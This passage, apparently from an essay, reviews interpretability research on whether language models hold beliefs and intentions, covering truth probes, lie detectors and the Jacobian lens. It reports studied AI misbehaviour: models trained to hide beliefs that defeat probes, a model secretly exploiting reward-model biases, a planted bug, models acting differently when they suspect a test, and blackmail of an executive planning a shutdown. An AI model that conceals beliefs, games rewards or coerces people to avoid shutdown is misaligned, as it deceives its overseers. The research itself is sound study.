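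Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, whose 94% accurate classifier came up earlier, offer an explanation. They conclude that models encode truth in a plane spanned by two directions. The general direction, g, separates true statements from false ones. The polarity-sensitive direction, s, also separates them, but with the sides reversed for negated statements. Ignoring the part that depends on the topic, we can write the activation as tg + tps, where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

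In affirmative statements p is always 1, so activations always change along g and s together, and a simple probe may learn the direction g + s. Suppose, for illustration, that g has length 1, s has length 2 and they are at right angles. Each score in the table is the dot product of an activation and the direction the probe learned, and a score above zero means "true".

| Statement | t | p | Score along g + s | Score along g |
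|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | −1 | 1 | −5 | −1 |
| Sydney is not the capital of Australia | 1 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| Canberra is not the capital of Australia | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |

The probe along g + s classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated statement incorrectly. Training on both kinds of statement lets researchers separate g from s, and Bürger and colleagues report that g generalises to new statements and subjects.

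In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argue that large enough models represent truth along a clear linear direction. Their probes carried over from one data set to another, and they could make a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse, by intervening on its activations. These results support accuracy and uniformity, and the interventions are some evidence of use. Simon Goldstein and Levinstein still find the evidence on use unclear. A model can use such a representation to process the sentence "This statement is true" without relying on it when it gives directions or writes code.

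The newest results raise further doubts about uniformity. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors: two probes, one detector based on the model's output probabilities, and a judge that read the model's written reasoning. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, all four detected prompted lies better in more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and state the opposite. On these, the probes and the probability-based detector did much worse. Only the judge still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing would give 0.5).

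Cooney notes that the judge had an advantage, because the experiment had used written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. But the drop in the other detectors' scores is hard to dismiss. A direction that separates truth from falsehood in ordinary statements or prompted lies may not show what a model has learned in training to conceal.

### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue that a state could meet all four conditions without being a belief. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating a proposition as good enough to act on even if one doesn't believe it. A defence lawyer may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent while believing the opposite. Acceptances guide behaviour, fit together to some degree and cover many subjects, and most of them may be true. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same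 across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with what is at stake.

A probe that only labels statements true or false can't detect whether the model believes the user about Sydney or merely accepts the claim for the sake of the conversation. To find out, we would have to change the evidence and the stakes separately. For example, the user might say they are about to book a flight to see the Australian parliament. This makes a wrong answer more harmful without adding evidence about the capital, so if the model now says Canberra, it had probably only accepted "Sydney".

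Friedman and Duede conclude that research should start from behaviour across varied contexts. They borrow a comparison from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubt that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. One of their examples comes from Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their opinions on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then let them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede think that anyone deciding how to deploy a model can use this result without settling whether the model has beliefs.

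The best reply is that researchers can vary the context and measure activity inside the network at the same time. If activity along a truth direction changed with the stakes while the evidence stayed the same, the direction would represent something closer to acceptance than belief. Friedman and Duede doubt that anyone yet knows how to design a data set for this, but a behavioural experiment on acceptance needs the same set of contexts. They also acknowledge that a model may respond differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, which weakens behavioural evidence. They are right that we need to know how belief and acceptance would differ in behaviour before we can look for either in a network, but it doesn't follow that behaviour alone must decide between them.

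Friedman and Duede raise a similar objection about intentions. The philosopher Iwan Williams compared two kinds of representation with what philosophers expect of an intention. One is the function vector, which researchers build from the outputs of the attention heads that matter most when a model learns a task from a few examples. The other is a feature for the rhyming word that a model is going to write at the end of a line. Williams argues that both can represent abstract things, can concern text at least ten tokens ahead, and plausibly have the function of bringing about what they represent. They are less like commitments, because a rival rhyme can keep influencing the line after the model has settled on another. Friedman and Duede answer that people also keep a Plan B in mind and choose a Plan A that leaves it open. That seems fair, but it makes commitment harder to test, because a fallback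 plan and an unsettled choice could affect the line in the same way.

### Words a model could say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran a more direct test of planned rhymes with a new way of reading activations, the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the model's present and later outputs across many contexts. For each layer they compute

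J = average of ∂h′ / ∂h,

where h is the vector in the residual stream at one position in that layer, and h′ is the final layer's vector at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the matrix that normally produces the logits, gives a score for every token. The top tokens are words that the activation would tend to make the model say, even if it isn't about to say them now.

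Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of that second line, the lens already showed "fight". When the researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap changed "coming" as well as the rhyme word, so the representation of the ending had helped select the words before it.

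The same method worked on unspoken steps in reasoning. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, the swap made the expected new answer the most probable one 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues also built representations of the unspoken step without the lens, by averaging activations much as one would to make a probe. They split each representation into a combination of a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only about 10 to 15% of the variation, yet exchanging it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Exchanging the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the lens directions downstream. Most of what an ordinary probe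 picks up for a concept may therefore contribute little to the model's reasoning, so requiring that the model use a representation is a far stricter test than requiring that a probe detect it accurately.

In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. This resembles the case of Alice and her office. "It believes the passage is in Spanish, so it continues in Spanish" fits the behaviour, and the lens shows "Spanish" during both tasks, but the state that the lens detects causes only the choice of author, not the continuation. An interpretationist can keep the explanation, but a representationalist has to say which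 inner state is the belief, since the model must also carry information about the language somewhere the lens doesn't detect.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a companion article, compares the representations that the lens finds with the small part of brain activity that people can describe, control and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. For explaining outputs, it matters more that the lens can reveal influences that are not visible in behaviour. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learned from e-mails that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these words and related ones, the model's reasoning called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and the model attempted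 blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. The edit may have disturbed the model in other ways, but researchers could not have learned from the unedited runs that signs of a test were helping to prevent blackmail.

The lens doesn't yet provide the log that Chalmers wants. Gurnee and colleagues concede that it shows a "bag of concepts" but not how the model combines them. "Fake" was prominent in the lens's output both when Claude Opus 4.5 read false search results and when Opus 4.6 was about to insert an invented bug into some code. The word fits a belief that the results are fake in the first case and an intention to fake something in the second, but researchers have to use the surrounding text to decide which.

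Goals raise the same problem. Another model in the study had learned about certain biases in reward models, the programs that score responses during training, and had learned to exploit them secretly. For example, it tended to add chocolate to recipes. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, but showed neither word in a comparison model without this training. The researchers had chosen the goal, so they had the independent information about goals that Chalmers says probes usually lack. But the model had also learned beliefs about reward models, and the two words could reflect those beliefs rather than the goal. A more direct test would be to remove the directions for both words and see whether the model still adds chocolate to recipes.
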